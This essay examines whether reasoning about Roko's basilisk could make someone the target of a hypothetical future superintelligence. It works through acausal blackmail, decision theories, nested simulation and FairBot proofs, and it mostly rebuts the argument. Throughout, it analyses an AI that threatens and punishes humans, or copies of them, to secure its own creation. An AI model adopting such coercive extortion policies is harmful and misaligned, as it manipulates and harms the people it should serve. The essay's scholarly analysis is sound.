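# Can Thinking About Roko's Basilisk Make You Its Target?

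## Roko's argument and the decision theory behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as Roko, set it out in July 2010. The basilisk of legend is a reptile whose glance kills, and in a 1988 story the science-fiction writer David Langford applied the word to an image that harms anyone who sees it. LessWrong users borrowed the term because Roko's idea seemed to work in a similar way. By Roko's reasoning, only people who had considered such an AI could be in danger from it.

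Whether thinking about Roko's basilisk can make someone its target is a question in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Someone (the thinker) who only reasons about a possible superintelligence (the AI) does nothing that anyone else can observe, so the thinker is at risk only if the reasoning itself gives the AI a motive to threaten them. The self-targeting argument is the claim that it does. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the affair, commenters broadly rejected Roko's reasoning, objecting that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past. That objection is decisive under the standard decision theory but open to challenge under the newer ones that Roko drew on.

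### What Roko proposed

Roko wrote for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. Many of them hoped that a well-designed superintelligence would remove those threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that such a system pursue what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" of 23 July 2010, Roko suggested that an AI with this goal might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income.

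Every day without a benevolent AI, people die whom it could have saved. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, puts the figure at more than 150,000. An AI that cared about those people would therefore prefer to have come into existence sooner. Donors who expected punishment for holding back would give more, and the extra money would make a good outcome more likely. So an AI that added up benefits and harms across everyone might accept punishing a few people if that meant it would exist sooner. Roko called this unjust and "oh-so-very utilitarian".

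He then turned to a donor who follows the argument this far and decides to give more to stay safe. For anyone "thinking like that", he wrote, "the CEV-singleton is even more likely to want to punish you". A singleton is a single superintelligent AI in control of the future. The self-targeting argument begins with this claim, for which he gave very little reasoning. On the plainest reading, "thinking like that" means letting the prospect of punishment affect how much one gives, which would make people who respond to threats the likelier targets. The LessWrong entry says Roko's reason was instead that people who have thought about the argument have a better chance of mentally simulating the AI's source code. Someone could be frightened into donating without an accurate idea of how the AI would decide, or understand the AI perfectly and still refuse to donate. For a threat of this kind to bring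 in money, the same person would need both to understand the AI and to be moved by the threat.

Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build an AI on the CEV plan, though popular retellings often present it as an appeal for donations. In the comments he asked for a replacement "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He also suggested that worried donors could avoid punishment by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give away any winnings. If every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch, some version of the donor would win and donate the money, and Roko supposed that the AI would count this as the donor having done their share.

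### Two problems about predicted choices

The AI in this story arrives after the donations, so its punishments cannot cause them. Roko's argument therefore needs what writers on the subject call acausal influence, which works through correlated or predicted decisions rather than physical cause and effect. Two puzzles that philosophers had already debated for decades make the idea worth taking seriously, even though it sounds like magic.

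In Newcomb's problem, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

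An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The contents of the box are already fixed when the agent chooses, so the agent assigns some probability *p* to the million being there and uses the same *p* for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so the agent takes both.

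Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Here *p* differs between the two acts, because learning that you had taken only the opaque box should make you expect it to contain the million, while learning that you had taken both should make you expect it to be empty. With a nearly perfect predictor, the expected payoff is about $1,000,000 for taking one box and about $1,000 for taking both, so the EDT agent takes only the opaque box.

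Logical decision theories recommend the same act for a different reason. An agent who follows one chooses as if settling what their decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor can only have been so reliable by working out what that procedure would do, so the agent's choice settles both what the procedure outputs now and what the predictor found yesterday. The opaque box is full if the procedure outputs taking only that box, and empty if it outputs taking both.

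The second puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. The LessWrong entry gives these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get nothing, they get $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, they get nothing | $1 each |

If the other player is an exact copy of you, facing the same situation in another room, you will both make the same move even though neither of you can affect the other. If *q* is the probability that the copy cooperates, a CDT agent values cooperation at 10*q* dollars and defection at 15*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 14*q* + 1. Defection is worth 4*q* + 1 dollars more for every value of *q*, so both copies defect and each gets $1. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. An agent with a logical decision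 theory treats both moves as the result of a single decision. Under either theory, the choice is between $10 and $1, so both copies cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality, and according to Oesterheld, its defenders extend it from exact copies to opponents who are similar enough.

EDT and the logical theories agree in these two cases but disagree in others. In a stock example, smoking is harmless, but a single gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because choosing to smoke would be evidence that it has the gene. An agent with a logical decision theory smokes because whether it has the gene does not depend on anyone's prediction of its decision.

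The logical family includes timeless decision theory (TDT), proposed by Yudkowsky; updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed next; and functional decision theory (FDT), a later version from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. UDT's distinguishing feature is that the agent first picks a policy, a rule fixing what to do in every situation it might meet, and then acts on it. None of these theories has the standing of CDT, which the LessWrong entry calls the most popular theory among working decision theorists. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after a journal had rejected the paper, and explained why he thinks their account is wrong. The theories were also unfinished when Roko used them, so he was reasoning about what a TDT agent would do before anyone had specified exactly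 what a TDT agent is. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT put off the formal statement of the algorithm, and the LessWrong entry concedes that nobody has fully formalized UDT.

### Alice and Bob

Roko's argument needs a threat that can work without being carried out, and ordinary blackmail already has this feature. *The Blackmail Equation*, a post that retells a model Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes a stranger who can expose a countess's affair with a baron. If he credibly commits himself to exposing her unless she pays, she generally pays, and he doesn't expose her. This holds even if the blackmailer is the baron himself, whom exposure would also ruin. If his threat is certain to succeed, he doesn't risk ruin by making it, because he will never have to carry it out.

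Acausal blackmail, which some writers prefer to call acausal extortion, is a threat that the threatener never sends and that works only because the target predicts the threatener would carry it out. The LessWrong entry explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, but she is certain that Bob will exist later, and she knows his source code exactly. His program makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. No message passes between them, and Bob could not send one to Alice. But she can work out from his program what follows from each of her options, and conclude that she had better leave the money.

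The threat depends entirely on Alice's knowledge of Bob's future program. If she didn't know about it, it would have no effect on what she does. Because she does know, she considers what Bob would do when she makes her decision, just as the countess considers the baron's demand. Her knowledge also ties Bob's decision to hers. To the extent that Alice predicts Bob accurately, she has something like a copy of his decision procedure in her head, so when Bob determines what that procedure outputs, he also determines what she found when she predicted him. This is the structure of Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor.

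Suppose first that Bob follows CDT. By the time he can act, the money has either arrived or not. If it has not, punishing Alice would use up resources without getting him the money, so he does not punish her. He also cannot commit himself beforehand, as the baron does, because he can act only after she has chosen. Alice knows all this from reading his code, so the threat fails and she keeps her money.

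A Bob who follows UDT compares policies. Let *m* be the value to him of Alice's money and *c* what he would lose by punishing her. If Alice will give in to a threat she can foresee, a policy of punishing refusal gains him *m* and he never loses *c*, while a policy of never punishing gains him nothing. He therefore adopts the first policy, and he would stick to it even if Alice refused, because he chose a policy and not a single act. A Bob who follows plain EDT would not punish her, because once he knows that the money has not come, punishing Alice can no longer be good news about whether it will. The argument therefore requires an AI that not only takes one box in Newcomb's problem but also sticks to a policy, at a loss to itself, after learning that the policy has failed.

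Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that the obvious objection to Roko, that the AI has no reason to follow through on its threat, is an application of causal decision theory (CDT). Most of philosophers' arguments against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore also count against that objection. Someone who thinks it foolish to defect against their own copy cannot dismiss the AI's threat merely because the future does not cause the past.

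They can still resist the step from cooperation to blackmail. Two copies who cooperate both end up better off than if they had both defected, so each has reason to want the correlation between them. Alice has no such reason, because she would do better if Bob made no threats. Whether his policy benefits him also depends on her response. If she refuses whatever his program contains, a policy of punishing her gives him −*c*, while leaving her alone gives him zero. The LessWrong entry notes that nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, so Alice's surrender is an assumption of the case.

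In Roko's argument, the thinker takes Alice's place, the AI takes Bob's, and a donation replaces the money. Two of the stipulations about Alice and Bob don't hold here. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, whereas the AI is one possibility among many, and the donation is partly meant to make it more likely to exist. Alice also has Bob's exact source code, while the thinker has only some general ideas about superintelligence from reading. Roko argued that a threat of this form could be rational for the threatener, but he did not show that a human is ever in Alice's position.

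### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky answered Roko angrily in the comments. He told readers not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give an AI a motive to follow through. Roko had written only that certain donors were likelier targets. Yudkowsky supplied the mechanism, and his reply is the clearest early statement of the self-targeting argument. In the same comment, he doubted that anyone careless enough to try would know enough detail, and he was not sure that he did himself. He also thought it obvious, though unproven, that the right response was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. He wrote in his notice that the distress of some readers was sufficient reason,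 even if everything in the argument turned out to be false. The ban on the topic lasted more than five years.

Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong believed the argument. Yudkowsky disputed this in 2014, writing that the idea of Roko's post being correct about CEV "never occurred to me for a fraction of a second". He said he had removed the post because some unknown variant of the argument might work and nobody would benefit from reading about any of them. He also gave separate reasons to doubt that any version works, including that an AI would rather have people believe its threat than use resources to punish anyone. He was recalling events from four years earlier and had a reputation to defend, but his account fits what he wrote at the time reasonably well. In his 2010 comment, he described a general danger from thinking in detail about blackmailers of any kind, and he did not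 endorse the claim that an AI built to serve human values would behave as Roko described.

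## How thinking about the AI is supposed to make you its target

Neither Roko nor Yudkowsky set out the steps that lead from thinking about an AI to becoming its target. The case of Alice and Bob supplies the missing ones, and together they make an argument with five premises:

1. In reasoning about the AI, the thinker models its decision about whether to punish people who refuse to help it.
2. The model ties the thinker's choice to the AI's, because the thinker acts on what the model predicts and the prediction depends on what the AI would really do.
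3. This tie gives the AI a reason to adopt a policy of punishing people who refuse.
4. The AI would follow through on the policy once the thinker had refused.
5. The AI could pick out this particular thinker.

The conclusion is that the thinker's own reasoning created the threat, since the AI would otherwise have had no reason to threaten them.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is easy to meet, because a model here is any representation of an agent, however rough, that someone uses to predict it. Anyone who wonders how a superintelligence would treat non-donors has one. It is less clear which AI the model represents. A great many superintelligences are possible, and some might punish people for helping a rival. Someone who objects that the thinker has not modelled any AI that will actually exist is disputing premise 1.

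Premise 2 is much more demanding, because it requires the thinker's prediction to depend on what the AI would decide. Someone who believes the AI punishes refusers because they read it in a magazine would have read the same article and believed it even if the AI were going to leave everyone alone.

A story that Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, made up on Reddit shows that correctly guessing an AI's threat doesn't give the AI a reason to make it. In the story, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, a New Yorker called Tom daydreams about an AI called Egbert that will hurt puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. Egbert exists, but the two never meet. It knows of Tom only because it chose to simulate an arbitrary human who happened to think of an AI like Egbert. Each imagines the other accurately, and Tom buys the books. But Tom would have had the same daydream and bought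 the same books if Egbert had decided to leave the puppies alone, so Egbert gains nothing from its policy. Even if Egbert is by definition an AI with this policy, Tom's daydream did not give it a motive for the policy.

The AI must also know that the thinker can predict it, because otherwise it could not expect its policy to influence the thinker. According to the LessWrong entry, following through on blackmail against an agent with a logical decision theory takes "a large amount of shared information and trust". A superintelligence might be very good at predicting humans, but the argument also needs a human who can predict the superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even if they were trying to. Anyone who doubts that a human can simulate a superintelligence is therefore questioning premise 2. Even if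 a rough prediction is possible, premise 3 may not follow, since the AI might gain less from being roughly predicted than it would lose by carrying out the punishment.

Premise 3 also depends on how the thinker responds, just as Bob's policy depended on Alice, so one objection to it is that the thinker can simply refuse. Another objection concerns personal identity. The AI might arise long after the thinker's death, when it could punish only a copy of them, and *Roko's basilisk* contends that the threat is empty for anyone who does not regard the copy as themselves. But a thinker could care about a copy they regarded as someone else, just as Tom buys the books for the sake of the puppies.

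Two objections to Roko's argument target premise 4, although the premise may look redundant because an agent that follows UDT carries out whatever policy it has adopted. The first is that punishment cannot change the past. The second is that an AI would rather have people believe the threat than use resources to carry it out.

Premise 5 requires the AI to establish that a particular person lived, modelled its decision and refused. A forum post leaves a record of its author's reasoning, but a private thought may leave none. Some LessWrong users worried enough about this to discuss erasing the evidence of themselves. *Roko's basilisk* objects that accurately reconstructing a dead person would take a vast amount of data that would no longer exist. The AI could learn that someone had not donated from far less data, but it could not learn from that data whether a threat would have changed the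 person's mind, which it must know to gain from threatening them.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and each one makes it less likely. A few months after his post, Roko returned to LessWrong and wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. He put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500 but did not say how he got that figure. Even if the AI were certain to exist, each premise would need a probability of about 29% on average, given the ones before it, for all five to hold with a probability of 1 in 500. If Yudkowsky is right about what humans know, premise 2 is much less likely than 29%.

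### Motive, eligibility and evidence

People who say that thinking about the AI is dangerous can mean three different things. The motive claim is that thinking about the AI gives it a reason to threaten you that it would otherwise lack. This is the conclusion of the five premises and what Yudkowsky warned about in 2010. David Auerbach made a similar claim in *Slate* in 2014, in a passage that the LessWrong entry quotes. He wrote that for anyone committed to timeless decision theory, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen". His reason was that an AI would blackmail you if it saw that doing so would get your help. That is a reason to worry about being willing to give in, but a person can think about the trade for years without being willing to give in.

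The weaker eligibility claim is that the AI has its policy anyway, and thinking about the AI only makes you one of the people the policy applies to. Similarly, a tax on everyone who had heard of the tax would apply to you once you heard of it, even though you had no part in passing it. Roko's wording fits this reading, since his AI punishes donors "who knew about existential risks". So do the complaints of commenters who felt that just reading his post had made their punishment more likely, because the AI would know they had read it.

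An AI would have some reason to punish only people who knew about its threat, since the threat cannot influence anyone else. But its motive would have to come from the group as a whole, and one more reader would add almost nothing to that motive. Showing that an AI would punish informed non-donors as a group would therefore support the claim that knowing about the threat makes a person eligible for punishment, but it would not show that any one person's thinking had created the threat.

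The evidence claim is that thinking about the AI is a sign that you are already inside one of its simulations, because an AI that predicted people by simulating them would produce minds with these same thoughts. Stuart Armstrong introduced an argument of this kind on LessWrong in February 2010, five months before Roko's post, and according to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko did not use it. If the claim is true, thinking about the AI is evidence about where you are but doesn't change what the AI wants. The claim also doesn't need premise 2, since an AI running a simulation of you can affect you by ordinary cause and effect.

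### Blackmailing oneself

If the motive claim is right, the thinker takes part in their own blackmail by working out the threat for themselves. The baron has to tell the countess what he will do, and she may hear it whether she wants to or not, but nobody tells the thinker anything. It is as if the countess had to work out what the baron's letter would say and write it herself.

"Self-blackmail" is accurate only in the sense that the target delivers the threat. The AI still chooses whether to punish and receives any gain. The baron's threat also fails if the countess cannot read his letter, but nobody would say she blackmails herself by reading it.

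A self-fulfilling fear is different because it needs no second agent. Someone who lies awake worrying that they won't sleep has brought about what they feared. Some of the harm connected with the basilisk, including the distress of frightened readers, comes about this way. *Roko's basilisk* compares the threat to a voodoo doll, which works only on believers. The comparison fits the fear better than the blackmail, because believing in an AI's threat does not make the AI carry it out.

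Yudkowsky made the same distinction in his 2010 comment, which refers to people "motivated by true rather than imagined blackmail". He suggested that a benevolent AI could cancel out what such people did under pressure, so that blackmailers would gain nothing from them. Someone who gives in to an AI they made up is responding to imagined blackmail, however firmly they believe in it.

### Three people

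Suppose premises 1 and 2 hold for everyone who understands the idea, so they can all correctly predict what the AI would do. Consider three people: one has never heard of the idea, one understands it and would refuse to comply no matter what the AI did, and one understands it and complies.

| | Can they foresee the threat? | Would it change what they do? | Could the AI gain by threatening them? |
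|---|---|---|---|
| **Never heard of the idea** | No | No | No |
| **Understands it and refuses** | Yes | No | No |
| **Understands it and complies** | Yes | Only if they would not have helped otherwise | Only if they would not have helped otherwise |

The condition in the last row matters because some people would help the AI whatever its policy was. The compliance difference is how much more likely the thinker is to comply if the AI would really punish than if it would not. Alice pays only because Bob's code contains the threat, so her compliance difference is 100 percentage points. The difference is zero for the refuser, and also for someone so frightened by the story that they have a 90% chance of donating whether or not the AI would punish anyone. An AI has no reason to adopt a real policy of punishment to influence that person, because they would be just as likely to donate without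 one.

The refuser has done all the reasoning that the complier has done, but has given the AI no motive to make a threat. So even if we grant the first two premises, reasoning about the AI does not by itself create a threat. Premise 3 needs the further assumption that the thinker would give in, which depends on their character or policy rather than on how much they have thought.

The people the AI could gain by threatening also do not match the people it would punish. It would punish those who refuse, but someone who will refuse regardless gives it no reason to have the policy, and someone who reliably complies is never punished. Only a person who might or might not give in could both give the AI a reason for the policy and end up punished under it. Roko's frightened donor, who gives more than before but less than everything, comes close to this. Wavering alone does not put anyone in danger,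 though, because the other premises would still have to hold.

A defender of the argument can reply that the AI might adopt a single policy of punishing refusal for everyone who understood the idea. It could see who had refused, but perhaps not who would have refused under any policy, and making exceptions might encourage others to refuse. If enough people complied because of the policy, the AI could have a reason to threaten a refuser. But this reply retreats from the motive claim to the eligibility claim, since the AI's reason for the threat would come from other people's willingness to comply, not from the refuser's own reasoning.

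## What it takes to simulate another agent in your head

The comparison of three people assumed premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is easy to meet, but premise 2 requires the thinker's model to tie their choice to the AI's, and whether it does depends on the kind of model. People who discuss the basilisk often call every kind of modelling "simulation".

### Four ways to model a chess program

Suppose you are playing against a chess program and want to know its next move. You could imagine a program that tends to sacrifice its queen. You could use a rough model, based on noticing that this program usually trades pieces when it is ahead. You could run a copy of it on your own computer from the same position. Or you could prove what it will do. If its code makes it play checkmate whenever it can do so in one move, no other line of code overrides that rule, and the board offers exactly one such move,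 you can work out the move without running the program.

Premise 2 requires that your prediction would have been different if the agent were going to decide differently. A copy of the program meets this requirement, at least if the program uses no randomness, because anything that changed the program's move would also change the copy's. A proof meets it because you could not have proved that the program would give checkmate if its code led it to do something else. Imagining the program's move does not meet it, because you would have pictured the same queen sacrifice whatever the program was about to play. A rough model meets it only to the extent that what you noticed about the program depends on how it chooses its moves.

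Some rough models of another agent use very little information about it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which programs that could read each other's code played the prisoner's dilemma. Many of them just searched the opponent's code for text that meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. A program could contain that text and still defect. Filan thought the approach didn't quite make sense on reflection, though such shortcuts could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent.

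You can watch a chess program play, but nobody can observe an AI that does not exist yet, so a rough model of it can rest only on general reasoning about what a superintelligence would do. When the thinker pictures the AI deciding to punish them, that decision is their own guess. If they then read a convincing rebuttal of Roko, they would picture the AI sparing them, although nothing about any real AI had changed. The guess might be right, as Tom's was about Egbert, but a lucky guess would not give the AI a motive to punish them.

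Two agents can also reach matching decisions without modelling each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's comparison with two good students who work on the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. If the thinker and the AI both correctly solved the same problem about threats, their answers might match in the same way. This is the most promising way for a human to satisfy premise 2, because a human can't run the AI or read its code.

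### Why nested simulation never ends

Simulating another agent is harder when that agent is also trying to predict you. In acausal blackmail, the thinker tries to predict whether the AI would punish a refusal, while the AI tries to predict whether the thinker would give in. The thinker's model of the AI therefore has to include the AI's model of the thinker, which itself includes the thinker's model of the AI.

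Suppose the thinker and the AI each predict the other by simulation. The thinker simulates the AI and complies if it punishes refusers. The AI simulates the thinker and punishes refusers if the thinker complies. The thinker starts to simulate the AI, but the AI's first step is to simulate the thinker, whose first step is to simulate the AI. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it, so none finishes. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch writes out the same series for two civilizations, A and B, as B(A), A(B(A)), B(A(B(A))) and so on. More computing power doesn't help, because the simulations only nest deeper before memory runs out.

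The thinker could stop after a few levels and assume an answer for the innermost one. If they assume that the innermost thinker complies, the AI simulating that thinker punishes refusers, the thinker simulating that AI complies, and so on outwards until the real thinker complies too. If they assume that the innermost thinker refuses, the AI simulating it doesn't punish anyone, and the real thinker refuses. Both results are consistent and nothing in the simulation favours either, so the thinker's conclusion only reflects the answer they assumed at the start. Giving each level a small random chance of stopping would also end the series, but then what the agent does when it stops would determine the result.

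In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) criticizes the blogger Scott Alexander's account of advanced civilizations in separate universes simulating one another. He claims that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. But even if no agent could reach an agreement by simulation, premise 2 could still be true, because agents can also prove things about each other.

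### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier writers had designed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It is safe but brittle, since two such programs defect against each other if their code is written differently. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

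The simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, just as both endings did in the nested simulation, but in this case the FairBots cooperate.

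The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic that applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if it can already prove P. This is surprising because one might expect it to be able to do so for every statement.

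Take two FairBots by different programmers. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does, so if *B* has a proof, *A* is true. In the same way, if *A* has a proof, *B* is true.
2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, they are both true.
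3. Anyone who has a proof of the combined statement "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of *A* and a proof of *B* from it.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the two programs and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
6. Each FairBot looks for a proof that the other cooperates, finds one, and cooperates.

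Each program only has to find a finite proof that covers both of them, so neither has to run the other or wait for it to finish. Mutual defection is ruled out because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument assumes that the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this assumption explicit when restating the proof. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can exploit a FairBot by defecting while the FairBot cooperates.

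A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. Critch (2023) explains it for a group of agents in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. Critch calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates whenever it can prove that it will. Payor's lemma is that if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then so is *x*. So if it is provable that the group cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy, then it is provable that the group cooperates.

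Being trustworthy here means that the group cooperates whenever it provably cooperates, and the proof assumes that the group cooperates if it is provably trustworthy. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. So if it provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy, and by assumption it then cooperates. This makes the group trustworthy. Since these steps prove that it is trustworthy, the same assumption implies that it cooperates. The reasoning ends even though the group's check on itself contains a further check on itself. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

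FairBot as defined can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. A version that checks every proof up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, so this cooperation doesn't depend on unlimited computing power.

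None of these papers is about blackmail, but the proof for two FairBots also applies to it. Suppose the thinker is a program that complies if it can prove that the AI punishes refusers, and the AI is a program that punishes refusers if it can prove that the thinker complies. Let *A* now be the statement that the AI punishes refusers, and *B* the statement that the thinker complies. Step 1 still holds, and the later steps don't depend on whether the outcome is good for both sides, so the AI adopts the threat and the thinker complies. If the thinker's program refused regardless of what it proved, the AI could not prove that the thinker complies and would not adopt the threat.

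So premise 2 can be true of some agents, and a program that reasoned this way would help to bring a threat on itself. The example stipulates that the thinker complies, just as Alice's compliance was stipulated, but it shows that the premise is coherent. The remaining question is whether a human could be anything like such a program.

### What the thinker lacks

The main thing a human lacks is the other agent's source code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up, and in the basilisk's case nobody has even written the AI's code. Step 1 of the proof came from reading the two programs, so without their text the thinker has nothing to reason from.

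The AI would also need an exact description of the thinker. A superintelligence might be able to produce one from good enough records. But the thinker would need the same description to follow the AI's reasoning about them, and they don't have it. People also don't reliably act on a simple rule. Someone who somehow found a proof that the AI punishes refusers might comply, refuse out of spite, or decide that the proof must contain a mistake. If the AI can't prove that they would comply, the two can't base their decisions on proofs about each other.

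Barasz and colleagues themselves deny that their results have direct implications among human beings, whose ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to the set-up. They claim only to have shown that a better approach to such decisions is possible, not that it is practical.

Humans also differ from a FairBot in reasoning with probabilities rather than certainties. LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma* reports that the lemma, unlike Löb's theorem, may have a probabilistic version. If so, uncertain agents could cooperate in a similar way, but the entry describes agents who have each other's source code. A probabilistic lemma would remove the need for certainty, but the thinker would still need something suitable to reason about, such as a program they had partly read.

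Critch thinks that informal arguments can do roughly what proofs do, and that moral philosophers have long made such arguments about which norms other minds might share. If so, humans can do at least some acausal reasoning. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that proofs are the right mathematical model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots. Still, the reviewer expects that some other mathematical justification of superrationality exists. A defender of the self-targeting argument could hope for the same, but so far the worked examples all involve agents who can read each other.

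### The detail objection and a reply

Most people who reject the self-targeting argument on these grounds say, less formally, that no human model of a superintelligence is detailed enough. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. Under his theory, even two players who both want to cooperate must first know certain things about each other. A target of blackmail would also need that kind of knowledge, and working hard to acquire it would only give a blackmailer a reason to follow through.

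*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post meant to reassure anxious readers, adds that simulating an AI finely enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it takes an enormous brain. The author would want one at least the size of a planet, though this is an impression rather than a calculation, and writes that a human "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count". The size requirement is the weaker part of the objection, because brain size limits only simulation, and you can sometimes predict what an agent will do without simulating it. For example, you can foresee that a chess program will deliver checkmate on its next move, even if you could not run the program by hand in a lifetime.

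The strongest reply to the detail objection starts from this kind of case. Most of what goes on in a superintelligence has no bearing on whether it punishes a particular human. The considerations that do are the simple ones in Roko's argument, which a human can follow. On this view, someone who works through the argument does the same reasoning that settles the AI's choice, just as Howard's students do the same sum as each other. It doesn't matter that the person understands nothing else about the AI.

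The reply runs into difficulty if the AI can go through the argument as a human would, in a sealed-off part of its mind, and then ignore the result. The thinker would then have matched the sealed-off reasoning but not the AI's decision. A defender can answer that an AI with a logical decision theory could not ignore the result, because the same reasoning determines both what the thinker concludes and what it is rational for the AI to do. Such an AI could discard the conclusion only if the argument was unsound, in which case the thinker was wrong to accept it.

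This answer preserves the link between the two decisions only for a thinker who has not made that mistake. The thinker needs to know whether the argument is sound given everything the AI knows, and they can't learn that by following the argument step by step.

### Whether the shared part settles the choice

Suppose the shared reasoning concludes that a threat would make people more likely to help. The AI must still weigh this against the downsides of punishing people, whatever else it values, and considerations that no human has thought of, any of which could lead it not to punish refusers. A thinker who has reproduced only the shared reasoning will make the same prediction and the same donation whatever the AI decides, so their compliance difference is zero.

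For premise 2 to hold, the shared part must settle the choice, and the thinker must have some reason to believe it does. In the chess case, you could check that no other line of code overrode the rule about checkmate. The FairBots could rely on step 1 because each had the other's whole program. If FairBot 2 had another line making it defect on Tuesdays, the proof would have failed on Tuesdays, and someone who had read only the rest of the program would not have known. Howard's students get the same answer because they have the whole sum in front of them. The thinker knows only a few of the factors in the AI's decision and doesn't know how many others there are.

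The detail objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. The thinker can leave out parts of the AI's mind, but needs grounds for believing that those parts wouldn't change the answer. Source code can provide those grounds, and sometimes general reasoning can too, even about agents far more capable than the thinker. For example, you can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you without predicting any of the moves, because almost any way a strong player might play against you leads to a win.

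A defender would have to say that almost any superintelligence would end up punishing refusers. But people who have studied the argument, including Roko and his critics, disagree about whether the AI would punish anyone. If following the argument were enough to reproduce the AI's decision, careful readers ought to agree about what it would decide. At most one side has reproduced the decision, and the people on that side have no way to check that they have.

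The correlation may not be exactly zero, since someone who reasons well about superintelligence in general may predict the AI's decision slightly better than chance. But that would not show that the thinker shares the AI's decision, which is a much stronger claim.

### A blackmailer no cleverer than the thinker

The objection that a human can't model the blackmailer in enough detail no longer seems to apply if the blackmailer is not a superintelligence. Suppose an alien of roughly human intelligence has an obedient superintelligence simulate people on Earth. The alien watches the simulated thinker realize that such an alien is possible, and decides to punish copies of the thinker unless they do what it wants. Because the alien makes the decision, the thinker apparently has to model only the alien, whose mind is no more complicated than their own.

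The thinker may lack the information needed to simulate the alien, although the objection about the size of human brains fails here. The alien bases its decision on what the superintelligence shows it about the thinker. To reproduce that decision, the thinker has to model both how the alien thinks and what it sees, which includes the thinker trying to predict the alien. This is the same nesting as before, and it still involves the superintelligence, which produces the alien's picture of the thinker. That picture may be far more detailed than any the thinker has of themselves.

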